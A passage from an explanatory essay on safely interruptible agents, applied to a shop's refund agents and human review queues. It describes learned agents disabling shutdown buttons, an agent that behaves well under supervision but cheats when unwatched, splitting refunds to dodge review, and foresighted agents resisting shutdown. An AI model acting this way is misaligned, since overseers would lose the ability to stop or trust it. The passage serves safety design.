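| After day 4 | 26 | 2 |
| After day 5 | 30 | 0 |
| After day 6 | 34 | 0 + 14 − 16 is below zero, so 0 |

The reviewers work no more than 16 hours a day in either column. This cap protects their time and helps them read each item properly, but it doesn't keep the backlog down without a limit on intake. Naito proves both points and adds that when demand grows at a compound rate, the share that reviewers can accept must keep shrinking. If the 20 hours of review work arriving each day grew by 30% a year, it would reach about 44 hours after three years, and 16 hours of review would cover only 36% of it.

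Measuring work in hours also accounts for bundled requests. An approval request for 20 refunds takes roughly as long to check as 20 requests for one refund each, so it uses about as much of the cap. If the agents' requests become harder to check, reviewers finish fewer of them.

A shop has options that a patent office lacks, because it decides which refunds need review. It could send fewer low-risk refunds to human reviewers, which Pan thinks is nearly always cheaper than hiring. If the shop limits intake, the six hours of work it turns away each day still wait in the inbox, as claims from customers who want their money. For some work, it's better to accept the backlog. According to Amazon Builders' Library, the systems that process orders on Amazon's own shop tend to keep accepting orders when they fall behind, and deal with the most urgent first.

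### Capacity limits and judgements about work

Much of the disagreement goes away once the shop separates two uses of a limit. One is to protect a machine, a budget or a reviewer's time. For example, the payment provider accepts only so many requests, and a reviewer can read only so many refunds in a day. A program can count these and enforce the limit at any hour. The other use is to decide whether the agents should be issuing the refunds at all. That decision takes judgement, and queue depth is weak evidence either way.

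Whether a deep queue is dangerous depends largely on what happens to items that nobody reviews. In the shop, a large refund can't go out without approval, so a backlog causes annoying delays but releases no money. Some systems let an action proceed if nobody objects within an hour. In those systems, a five-hour backlog means that most actions will go ahead unread. An automatic hold would then be justified, though changing the default would be better still. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends monitoring the depth of the approval queue to detect a build-up, and passing overdue requests to other reviewers or to a safe default. For refunds, the safe default is to keep holding the money.

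Other measurements indicate danger more directly than queue depth does. Claude Code's limit of three blocked actions in a row, for example, counts actions that a check has already judged risky. The shop could count refunds for which the warehouse has no record of a return. If that number rose sharply, a rule could alert the operator and hold further refunds, under a name such as "unmatched-returns", until a person had looked into it. The operator could then decide whether to pause everything. A false alarm would delay some refunds.

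Using the same design for queue depth, with an automatic stop and a human restart, would at least prevent the agents from restarting automatically when the queue shrinks. It would still stop the shop's agents on the morning of the coffee machine recall, and keep them stopped until somebody confirmed that nothing was wrong.

### Testing a combined design

A design for the shop can use depth without letting it touch the pause:

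1. If the shortest wait in the past three hours is more than an hour, the duty operator gets an alert.
2. Reviewers see the riskiest and most urgent refunds first. Anything more than a day old moves up, so that no customer waits forever behind newer cases.
3. The queue holds at most 16 hours of review work, which is one working day. Beyond that, the gate rejects new large refunds with the code "review-queue-full" and a time to try again.
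4. None of these rules can set or lift a pause.

Nobody seems to have tested such a design on working agents, but it can be checked against the situations described so far.

| Situation | What the design does | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| A recall brings 300 genuine large claims at nine | The queue reaches 15 hours of work. The operator gets an alert, and small refunds continue | Find more reviewers, or accept a day's delay |
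| Wrong refunds of $40 go out, too small for review | Nothing, because the queue stays short | Notice the refunds by other means, and press pause |
| Reviewers approve without reading | Nothing, because the queue gets shorter | Test the reviewers |
| Nobody answers the alert overnight | The queue fills up to its limit, and the gate rejects further large refunds | Clear the backlog in the morning |
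| The operator pauses refunds while 150 items are waiting | Reviewers clear the queue and its limit eases, but the pause stays in force | Lift the pause when the cause is fixed |

With alerts alone, 60 large refunds an hour over a twelve-hour night would leave 720 items in the queue, or 36 hours of work. The hard limit would stop an initially empty queue at 320 items. The agents keep the remaining claims and can try again when there is room.

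Adjusting the depth threshold won't close the gaps in the second and third rows. A cap on the total value of refunds per hour would limit the losses from small wrong refunds even if nobody noticed them. To test its reviewers, the shop could insert deliberately wrong refund requests and count how many they catch, with the gate blocking any they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this kind of test, as well as tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal.

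The hard limit creates a new weakness. An agent that can't get a $900 refund into the review queue might split it into three $300 refunds, each small enough to skip review, perhaps only to help a customer who has waited long enough. To prevent this, the gate has to add up all the refunds on an order before deciding whether they need approval. It should also stagger the agents' retry times, for the same reason that gates should stagger theirs after an outage.

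## The theory of safely interruptible agents

Training could teach agents to get round pauses, just as an agent can get round a refund limit by splitting one refund into three. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) worked out which learning algorithms learn to get round pauses and which don't.

### A robot that learns to stay indoors

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or go outside and carry boxes in. The robot is a reinforcement learner, which receives a numerical reward after each step. Carrying is more important, so its reward is 1, while the reward for sorting is 0.6. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward for that trip. This lowers the average reward for carrying to about 0.5, less than the reward for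 sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort.

Nobody intended the robot to learn to avoid going outdoors. The warehouse still needs the boxes brought in, and the person shut the robot down only because of the rain. In the robot's data, however, a shutdown is just something that happens outdoors. In a different building, the same kind of learning could lead the robot to disable the shutdown button.

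A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The value of an action is the total reward expected from taking it and then following some policy. A discount factor *γ* usually makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.5, a reward counts for half as much one step later and a quarter as much two steps later.

### Changing the agent instead of the world

Orseau and Armstrong's main idea is that an interruption should change the agent's actions, not its environment. Pressing the button makes the robot turn round and drive itself inside. The data then contain an ordinary action, "go in", instead of an external event that ruined the trip. Some algorithms can learn correctly from actions such as this, which they would not have chosen.

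An interruption scheme has three parts:

- *I(h)*, a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the history *h* of actions and observations so far. It could be 1 when a signal arrives from a remote control, or when a sensor detects the edge of a cliff.
- *θₜ*, the probability at step *t* that the agent responds when *I* is 1.
- *πᴵᴺᵀ*, the policy imposed during the interruption, such as standing still or driving indoors.

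If *π* is the agent's own policy, the interrupted policy chooses action *a* with probability

**INTᶿ(π)(a | h) = θₜ I(h) πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h)**

Suppose the robot would otherwise be certain to carry a box, the imposed policy is to go inside, *θ* is 0.9, and somebody has pressed the button. The robot then goes inside with probability 0.9 and carries the box with probability 0.1. Both *θ* and *I* are part of the agent's design and describe how it responds to the button, not how often people press it.

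### Why the button has to fail sometimes

The button works only nine times in ten so that the robot can keep exploring. If a person stopped the robot every time it reached the door, it would never carry a box and never learn that carrying one earns a reward of 1. The theory therefore lets *θ*, the probability that an interruption takes effect, approach 1 but keeps it low enough for the agent to keep trying every action.

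Under one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, an agent visiting a situation for the *n*th time acts at random with probability 1/√*n* and ignores the button with the same probability.

| Visits | Acts at random | Ignores the button | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The chance that the agent both ignores the button and explores on its *n*th visit to a state is 1/*n*. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent keeps getting new chances to explore even if a person presses the button on every visit. If each of the two probabilities shrank as 1/*n* instead, the chance of both would be 1/*n*². Those chances add up to only about 1.64, so the agent would explore without interruption only once or twice on average.

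Ignoring one press in ten after 100 visits would be unacceptable for a robot working near people, but the schedule covers the worst case, in which people interrupt every visit. If people don't interrupt a fixed share of the visits to each situation, the agent can explore during those visits, and *θ* can be 1 from the start. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, object that developers have to find a slow enough schedule by experiment. This objection is only partly fair because Orseau and Armstrong give explicit formulas, but anyone who wants a faster schedule does have to find out whether it works.

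### What "safe" means here

An agent is safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. To make this exact, let the agent run with interruptions until step *t*, then remove the button for good. Let *Bₜ* be the value of the best possible policy from that point, and *Vₜ* the value of the agent's own policy from the same point. The agent is safely interruptible in the strong sense if, for every *I* and every imposed policy, there is some sequence of *θₜ* approaching 1 for which, with probability one,

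**Bₜ − Vₜ → 0**

The weak sense requires only that the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero, which allows occasional lapses for exploration. Both values start from the same history because some mistakes are permanent, and the best a robot can do after driving off a cliff is to act optimally from the bottom.

This definition doesn't require the agent to maximize its reward while the interruptions continue. An agent that did so would be adapting to the interruptions, which is what the warehouse robot did wrong.

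### One choice, two algorithms

A small example without discounting shows how two standard algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, differ. A robot at a door can stay in, which gives a reward of 0.8 and ends the trip, or go out, which gives no immediate reward. Once outside, it can continue for a reward of 1.0 or turn back for a reward of 0. Half the time, an interruption forces it to turn back.

Both algorithms keep a table of estimates *Q(s, a)*, one for each action *a* in each state *s*. After each step, they move the estimate part of the way towards a target:

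**Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α × target**

The learning rate *α* sets how far the estimate moves. In Q-learning, the target is the reward plus the estimate for the best next action. In Sarsa, it is the reward plus the estimate for the next action that the agent actually takes. Both algorithms soon learn that continuing is worth 1.0 and turning back 0, but they disagree about going out:

| Trip | What happens outside | Sarsa's target for going out | Q-learning's target for going out |
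|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot continues | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | An interruption turns it back | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | An interruption turns it back | 0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | The robot continues | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Sarsa learns on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the behaviour the robot actually follows, interruptions included. It values going out at 0.5 and staying in at 0.8, so the robot stays in. Q-learning learns off-policy, so it can learn the value of the best behaviour while the robot does something else. The robot then goes out, because Q-learning values that at 1.0, above the 0.8 for staying in.

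Sarsa's estimate is the accurate one while the interruptions last. During that time, the Q-learning robot earns 0.5 a trip instead of the 0.8 it could earn by adapting to them. When the rain stops for good, it already behaves correctly.

The result also depends on what the software records. If it records the robot's proposed action, "continue", with the reward of 0 on interrupted trips, continuing seems to yield a reward of 1.0 half the time and 0 the other half. Q-learning then assigns a value of 0.5 to both continuing and going out, so the robot stays in.

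Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, found that this detail mattered in practice. They trained two algorithms to control a robot in a simulated warehouse, where one cell of a corridor stops the robot half the time until the episode ends. The robot can disable these interruptions by taking a longer route over a button. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to use the button. Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, did not, but only because the researchers had changed the code to record the imposed action instead of the proposed one.

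### What Orseau and Armstrong proved

Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense, under these conditions:

1. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
2. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and rewards stay within fixed limits.
3. The learning rates shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.
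4. The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions, while its own random exploration fades to zero.
5. *θ* approaches 1.

The proof is short because Q-learning's target doesn't contain *θ*. Interruptions change how often the agent visits each state, but not what it learns from a visit. If the agent visits each state without limit, a standard convergence theorem applies. The estimates then approach the true values of the uninterrupted task, and as exploration fades, the agent's own policy picks the best action.

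Sarsa isn't safely interruptible even in the weak sense. Its estimates converge to the values of the interrupted policy, and Orseau and Armstrong built a small environment in which this permanently leads it to the wrong policy. One route gives a reward of 0.9 at every step and avoids all interruptions. Another gives 1 at every step but passes through a state where an interruption forces an action with no reward. With *γ* at 0.5, the 0.9 route is worth 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 1.8, and the other is worth 2 without interruptions. Once *θ* is at least a half, the interrupted route is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to take the 0.9 route. If the button were then removed, its policy would still be worth 0.2 less than the best one, however long it had trained.

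A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. The modified version, Safe Sarsa, computes its target using a new action sampled from the agent's own policy instead of the action the interruption imposed. In the door example, the robot turns back, but the update for going out uses the value of continuing, because the robot would have continued without the interruption. The target therefore no longer depends on *θ*, and the rest of the proof follows the one for Q-learning.

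These algorithms need small environments where the agent can recover from mistakes. Another theorem covers an idealised agent, designed earlier by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, that no real computer could run. The theorem applies in any environment that is deterministic and that a computer program could simulate. The agent finds the first environment in a list of all such environments that fits everything observed so far, and acts optimally for it. Occasionally it explores at random for a stretch of steps, and these stretches slowly get longer.

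Orseau and Armstrong prove that a slightly altered version is safely interruptible in the weak sense if *θₜ* = 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1). The agent rejects environments as the evidence rules them out but never rejects the true one, so it must eventually settle on one. The proof then has two parts:

- Exploration becomes rare, so the agent spends almost all its time following the policy for the environment it settled on.
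- That policy must be good enough. If it kept losing reward, a long enough stretch of uninterrupted exploration would expose the error, and such stretches keep occurring forever.

The original agent explored so rarely that *θ*, the probability of obeying an interruption, would have had to follow 1 − 1/log(log *t*). After a million steps, the agent would ignore about 38% of interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong made it explore more often, which reduces this to about 7%.

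"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a highly capable agent that is indifferent to interruption. This is a counterexample to the worry that any sufficiently capable agent, such as a superintelligent system, would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. But the agent is indifferent because its designers had it plan as if its own policy would always be in charge, and another equally capable agent could plan differently.

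Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of learning a table of values, can be made safely interruptible as easily. Their definition also doesn't suit scheduled interruptions. If the robot stops at two o'clock every morning, people want it to put down its box beforehand, and an agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted won't do that.

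### Deleting the evidence

*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example of how a simpler remedy, discarding every episode that contains an interruption, can backfire. Without discounting, one action is worth 1/2. The other leads to either a good state or a bad one, and is worth 1/3 on average. If people always interrupt the agent in the bad state and the software deletes those episodes, only the good outcomes remain, so the worse action appears to be worth 2/3. The agent then switches to that action, so it reaches the bad state more often and is interrupted more often.

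Riedl and Harrison suggest switching the robot's sensors and motors to a simulation of its surroundings when somebody presses the button. The agent goes on working and earning reward there while a person moves the real machine to safety. Afterwards, a frozen copy of the policy drives the machine back, and the learning agent stays in the simulation until the machine reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has ever received. Otherwise the agent would learn that interruptions reduce its reward because it has to travel back. The simulation also has to be accurate, because if work were easier there, the robot could learn to seek interruptions.

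Riedl and Harrison also explain why hiding the button from the robot doesn't solve the problem. A robot that happens to lock a door may get longer trials and more reward, and so learn to lock doors without ever detecting the button. Compensating the robot for lost reward is also hard, because the right amount has to go to the right states.

### When several agents learn together

Interruptions can also mislead an agent that nobody has interrupted. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Each car earns reward for speed and gets a small penalty for driving too close to the car in front. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. But he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close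 behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to tailgate, since the penalty is smaller than the reward it gains from going faster.

Then it snows, and Adam needs to slow down. His brake works perfectly well, but he doesn't dare use it.

Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't carry over to this case. It compares the agent with the best possible policy, but the best policy for Bob's car depends on what Adam's car does, and two cars that keep adapting to each other may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic* safe interruptibility, which looks at one learning step at a time. It has two conditions:

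1. There is some sequence of *θ* approaching 1 for which the agents still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
2. Given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action, the probability of each possible new estimate doesn't depend on *θ*:

**P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, s, a, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, s, a)**

This is weaker than the original definition. Interruptions can still push the agents into some states more often than others, and when there are several stable outcomes, that can make the agents more likely to settle on a particular one.

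Whether agents meet the second condition depends on what they observe. "Joint action learners" observe what every agent did and keep a separate estimate for each combination of actions. They satisfy the definition if they explore enough and their learning rule is neutral, meaning that, given the state, the actions and the current estimates, *θ* affects neither the rule nor the data. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa isn't. Bob's car would keep separate estimates for "Adam brakes and I keep my distance" and "Adam drives on and I keep my distance", so Adam's braking would not lower the second. The drawback is the size of the table, since fifty agents with two actions each have about 10¹⁵ combinations in every state.

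"Independent learners" keep estimates only for their own actions, and they fail. El Mhamdi and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match. Interruptions force agent A to play 0 and agent B to play 1. Suppose B currently prefers 1 but chooses at random with probability *ε*. When A plays 0, it earns the reward only if no interruption affects B and B's random choice happens to be 0:

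**P(reward) = (ε ÷ 2) × (1 − θ)**

With *ε* at 0.2, A earns the reward 10% of the time without interruptions and 1% of the time when *θ* is 0.9. A takes the same action in both cases, but its data depend on how often people interrupt B.

The remedy is to tell every agent after each step whether any of them was interrupted, and to discard the interrupted steps before learning. In the game, this restores A's chance to *ε* ÷ 2 for any value of *θ*. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners with this signal, a neutral rule and enough exploration satisfy the definition.

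Discarding episodes failed earlier, but discarding steps works in this model because the interruption comes before the outcome and depends only on the state and the agents' actions. The discarded steps are therefore no better or worse than the ones that remain. If people instead interrupt because they have seen a bad result, and the software deletes the step that led to it, the bias returns. An appendix to the paper shows this with an example in which a state disappears from the data. People often stop a machine because of what it has just done, so the software would have to keep the step that alarmed them and discard only the steps imposed by the interruption.

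The exploration condition also becomes extreme as the number of agents grows. The proof relies on moments when all the agents explore at once and no interruption takes effect. With 50 agents and one of the paper's schedules, the chance of such a moment after a million steps is roughly 1 in 10¹¹⁴. The schedule allows for people who try to interrupt every agent at every step, and El Mhamdi and colleagues expect faster schedules to work in practice.

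### When a supervisor replaces the action

A supervisor might do something subtler than switch an agent to a fixed policy, such as inspecting its plans and stepping in only if they look bad. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, cover such cases with what they call a modified-action Markov decision process. To the usual states, actions and rewards, they add a function

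**P_A(a | π, s)**

which gives the probability that action *a* happens in state *s* when the agent's policy is *π*. Without a supervisor, it equals *π(a | s)*. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, the supervisor's decision in one situation can reflect what the agent would do in another.

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in a small environment of this kind. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, but in 10% of episodes it is put in the one it didn't choose. Doing the task properly earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

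| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behaves | Cheats | 2.7 |

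The averages follow from the rewards and the 10% chance of landing in the other place. An honest agent that chose reality would average 1.8. All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the behaviour in the table.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa, learn as if their chosen actions always happened. Langlois and Everitt prove that both converge to the best policy for the unsupervised task if they keep trying every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa learns from the actions that actually happened. It avoids states where the supervisor will step in later, but doesn't account for the supervisor when choosing its current action. It converges only if its equations have a solution, which they sometimes don't. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward, so they adapt fully to the supervisor. In this case, the resulting agent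 cheated when its actions mattered, despite behaving well while it was watched.

Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest scores may be the best, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. That seems right for a test like this one, where aborting a task only loses points.

Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference to on-policy versus off-policy learning. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it learns on-policy, yet what it learns is unaffected by the supervisor. The difference depends on whether the learning target contains the action the agent would have chosen or the one that was taken. This can easily go wrong in policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* shows that the overridden steps themselves give such a method no learning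 signal.

This 2026 paper adds that the policy can therefore stay unreliable in states where interventions are common. However, the reward lost after an override still counts against the agent's earlier choices. This probably explains why A2C, a method of this kind, learned to use the button.

An agent that ignores changes to its actions may fail to avoid damage. In another of Leike and colleagues' environments, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random and it struggles to reach the goal. When Langlois and Everitt ran their four algorithms on versions of both environments, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can get both behaviours right by recording the action that happened in the case of interruptions, and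 the action the agent intended in the case of drunkenness, so that the random moves are treated as part of the environment. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that ignoring the override mechanism is generally suboptimal for the agent, so designers who want indifference have to build it into the learning rule.

Some roboticists want robots to learn from interventions rather than be indifferent to them, because an intervention shows what people dislike. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies robots that receive −1 whenever a person hits the emergency stop and 0 otherwise. In one test, the supervisor stops a simulated lander that descends too fast near the ground. An algorithm trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay off the ground. Pronovost and colleagues get better results by also keeping the new policy close to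 an earlier one that already contained some knowledge of the task. Their lander can learn from being stopped, which a safely interruptible one can't, but the method depends on people being able to see what the robot does, because a robot that could hide its descent would also avoid the penalty.

### The button has to work

All these theorems assume that the button works. In the formula, the imposed action happens whenever an interruption is due. The mathematics doesn't represent a lost message, a tool that keeps running after its cancellation, or a refund that has already reached the payment provider. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes in its definition of interruptibility that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. The theorems show only that certain algorithms don't learn to tamper to avoid losing reward to interruptions, not that the agent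 is unable to tamper.

An agent that is indifferent to interruptions doesn't act to preserve them either. In Leike and colleagues' warehouse, the button that disables the interruptions lies off the shortest route to the goal. If it lay on that route, a Q-learning robot would drive over it and disable them.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have chosen the right reward. People often stop an agent because something is wrong with its goals, and safe interruptibility doesn't help with that. An agent that has learned to act as if nobody will interrupt it again will resume the harmful behaviour when the interruption ends, unless somebody has changed the reward or retrained it.

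The guarantees hold in the limit of endless learning and don't bound the bias that remains after a given number of steps. The guarantees for Q-learning and Sarsa also require the agent to observe the full state of its environment and to keep a separate estimate for every state and action. An agent built on a language model meets neither requirement.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends Langlois and Everitt's model to simulated drones that see only part of the surrounding traffic and rely on a learned memory of earlier observations. During an override, this memory fills with observations from manoeuvres that the drone's policy didn't choose, and the risk of collision is higher after the policy regains control. The paper tests three designs that supply the memory with information about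 the interruption. The best one cut these later collisions by 74% compared with a standard design, without hurting performance when there were no interruptions. So an agent may need to know about an interruption to resume safely, even if it shouldn't learn to avoid the next one.

Agents that can foresee interruptions pose a harder problem. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky argues that the 2016 result changes only what an agent learns after an interruption. A more capable agent might work out in advance that a shutdown would keep it from its goal, and act to prevent it before anyone pressed the button. It would also have no reason to preserve the code that makes it indifferent to interruption. Orseau and Armstrong's idealised agent plans ahead and is still safely interruptible, so foresight doesn't by itself rule out safe interruptibility. But that agent is designed to leave interruptions out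 of its plans, while Yudkowsky is concerned with agents that take them into account.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related limit for agents that maximise a single stream of reward. No choice of reward makes such an agent meet all five of a standard set of criteria for corrigibility (letting people correct it) in every environment where it can switch itself off or tamper with its reward. Safe interruptibility is a much weaker requirement, and a safely interruptible agent could still tamper with its reward.

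## How far the theory applies to deployed agents

The shop's gate controls what its agents can do now, regardless of what they have learned. The theorems are about what agents come to prefer after many interruptions, so they matter to the shop only if pauses can change how its agents behave later.

### Matching the parts

| In the theory | In the shop | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| *I*, which determines when to interrupt | The pause record | *I* depends on what the agent has done and observed. The operator may press pause because a bank phoned |
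| *θ*, the chance that an interruption takes effect | The gate | *θ* may have to start below 1 so that the agent keeps exploring. The gate has to work from the first day |
| *πᴵᴺᵀ*, the imposed policy | The refusal, which tells the agent to save a note and end its turn | The gate blocks the refund, but the model still writes its own next message |
| The state | The conversation | The agent can't see the other 49 agents or the payment provider's records |
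| The reward | The score the shop gives each case when it retrains the agents | The theory assumes a correct reward, and the shop's score may be wrong |
| The update after each step | Monthly retraining | The model's weights stay the same in between |

The theory also has a different purpose from the shop's. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016), announcing Orseau and Armstrong's work, gave the example of a Mars rover training on Earth. Engineers shut it down and put it back whenever it strays, but nobody will do that on Mars, so the rover should learn to act as if nobody will interrupt it. The shop, however, will keep pausing its agents for as long as it runs them. An agent that acted as if pauses had ended might promise a customer a refund within the minute, when a pause could delay it. The shop only wants the theory to ensure that pauses don't teach its agents to hide doubtful refunds.

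### Agents with fixed weights

A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while customers use it, so pausing an agent does not change its underlying model. Orseau and Armstrong note that designers can let an agent learn the best policy first and add interruptions afterwards. The problem they address arises when people interrupt an agent that is still learning.

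A pause can still affect an agent with fixed weights. The refusal stays in the conversation, so the agent can react to it for the rest of the session by waiting or looking for another route. If the agents keep notes between sessions, one of them might write "refunds over $500 get us paused", and the others could act on that the next day. Staff can at least read and delete such a note.

A lesson learned through retraining is much harder to find because it is spread across billions of weights. If the shop trains next month's model on this month's logs, it has to decide what to do with the cases a pause interrupted.

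### Three ways to train on a paused afternoon

Suppose careful agents in the logs check with the warehouse before each refund and handle 80 cases in 100 correctly, while hasty agents skip the check and handle 60 in 100 correctly. Retraining should favour the careful habit, but whether it does depends on the kind of pause and how the shop scores the interrupted cases.

Maintenance pauses don't depend on the quality of the work, but careful cases take longer, so these pauses interrupt 40 in 100 careful cases and only 10 in 100 hasty ones. Within each group, they interrupt right and wrong cases at the same rate. Corrective pauses happen when the operator notices wrong refunds. They catch 30 of the hasty agents' 40 mistakes but only 4 of the careful agents' 20, because the careful agents' mistakes are harder to spot.

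| Treatment of interrupted cases | Apparent success after maintenance pauses | Apparent success after corrective pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Score them as failures | Careful 48%, hasty 54% | Careful 80%, hasty 60% |
| Delete them | Careful 80%, hasty 60% | Careful 83%, hasty 86% |
| Exclude the interrupted part, and score the final result after staff repairs | Careful 80%, hasty 60% | Careful 84%, hasty 90% |
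| Exclude the interrupted part, and score only the agent's own work | Careful 80%, hasty 60% | Careful 80%, hasty 60% |

Scoring interrupted cases as failures penalises the careful agents for being slow. Deleting those cases removes this penalty, but after corrective pauses it also removes most of the hasty agents' mistakes. The hasty agents then score higher, with 60 of 70 cases correct (86%) against the careful agents' 80 of 96 (83%). Armstrong warned in the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement that deleting histories can "change the behaviour of the agent in unfortunate ways".

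The third approach includes the agent's actions before and after the pause in the update, but leaves out the refusal and the wait. This approach suits a pause better than a permanent stop because paused work usually finishes, so there is a result to score. But staff may have recovered a wrong refund in the meantime. If the score includes their repairs, the hasty agents get credit for 30 cases that staff fixed. Somebody has to judge the agent's own work up to the pause, which takes more effort than checking the final result.

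The reason code in the pause record helps distinguish pauses for maintenance from pauses for suspected errors, but operators in a hurry sometimes pick the wrong code, and some pauses have more than one cause.

Excluding the interrupted turns may also leave a small penalty. *ProCredit* (2026), a study of training agents over many turns, proves that adding a turn that changes nothing delays every later reward. If each turn of delay reduces a reward by 5%, three extra turns for the refusal, the note and the restart reduce it to 0.95³, or about 86%, of its original value. The study isn't about pauses, but the same arithmetic would make paused cases look worse. The shop can avoid this by not counting those turns or not discounting later rewards.

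### What cut-off answers show

Nobody seems to have compared these treatments on pauses set by people. But developers of reasoning models have dealt with a related problem, because training usually cuts off answers that exceed a length limit.

*DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, originally penalised cut-off answers. This added noise, since a sound line of reasoning could lose marks just for being long. Masking those answers, so that they didn't count in the update, made training more stable and improved results on a mathematics test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule in a form that amounts to

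**L = −(Σᵢ mᵢ Σₜ gᵢₜ) ÷ (Σᵢ mᵢ |oᵢ|)**

where *gᵢₜ* is the learning signal from token *t* of answer *i* (a token is a word or part of one), and *|oᵢ|* is the answer's length. The mask *mᵢ* is 1 if the answer finished and 0 if the limit cut it off. One mask covers the whole answer, so this is deletion. Excluding only the interrupted part would need a separate mask for each token, set to 0 during the pause and 1 everywhere else.

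Later studies found that masking whole answers can backfire:

- *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that it helped with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, but that penalising cut-off answers worked better at 32,000.
- *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, also found clear benefits at 8,000 tokens. At 20,000, masking led to longer answers.
- In *VL Norm* (2025), masking produced the longest answers of the methods compared, probably because running over the limit no longer cost anything.

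The two columns of the shop's table suggest an explanation. A short limit cuts off plenty of good work, much as a maintenance pause does, so penalizing cut-off answers mostly punishes good work. At a long limit, more of the cut-off answers are failures, such as a model repeating itself without stopping, and masking excludes them from training. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from a different filter. Training on only the shortest 8 of every 16 answers was meant to make answers shorter, but they grew longer. The filter may have removed long wrong answers the model needed to learn from, according to the paper.

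A shop that deletes every paused case could likewise end up with agents that need pausing more often. The comparison is loose, because a length limit applies automatically while an operator chooses when to press pause. Still, the risk is a good reason to test a retrained model in a copy of the shop before letting it handle real refunds.

### Why the Q-learning theorem doesn't cover this

Language models usually learn by policy-gradient methods, which make the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. Leike and colleagues say these methods aren't safely interruptible, although a simple change can sometimes make them so.

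Interruptions don't affect Q-learning's target, but an ordinary policy-gradient update has no equivalent of that target. If a pause lowers a case's score, training can make everything the agent wrote before the pause less likely, including a sensible question to the warehouse.

The theorem also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations of 1,000 tokens, so an agent will rarely see the same one twice. A language model has to generalise between conversations, so it may apply what it learns from paused refunds to emails that nobody paused. The theorem also requires that the agent can return to any earlier state, but it can't return to the state before it sent an email.

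The shop has no proof that such training will or won't teach agents to avoid pauses, so it has to measure the effect.

### Why an agent might accept a pause

Perfect training data would stop agents from learning to avoid pauses, but it wouldn't give them a reason to accept one. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for such a reason in the knowledge of the person who can pause the agent.

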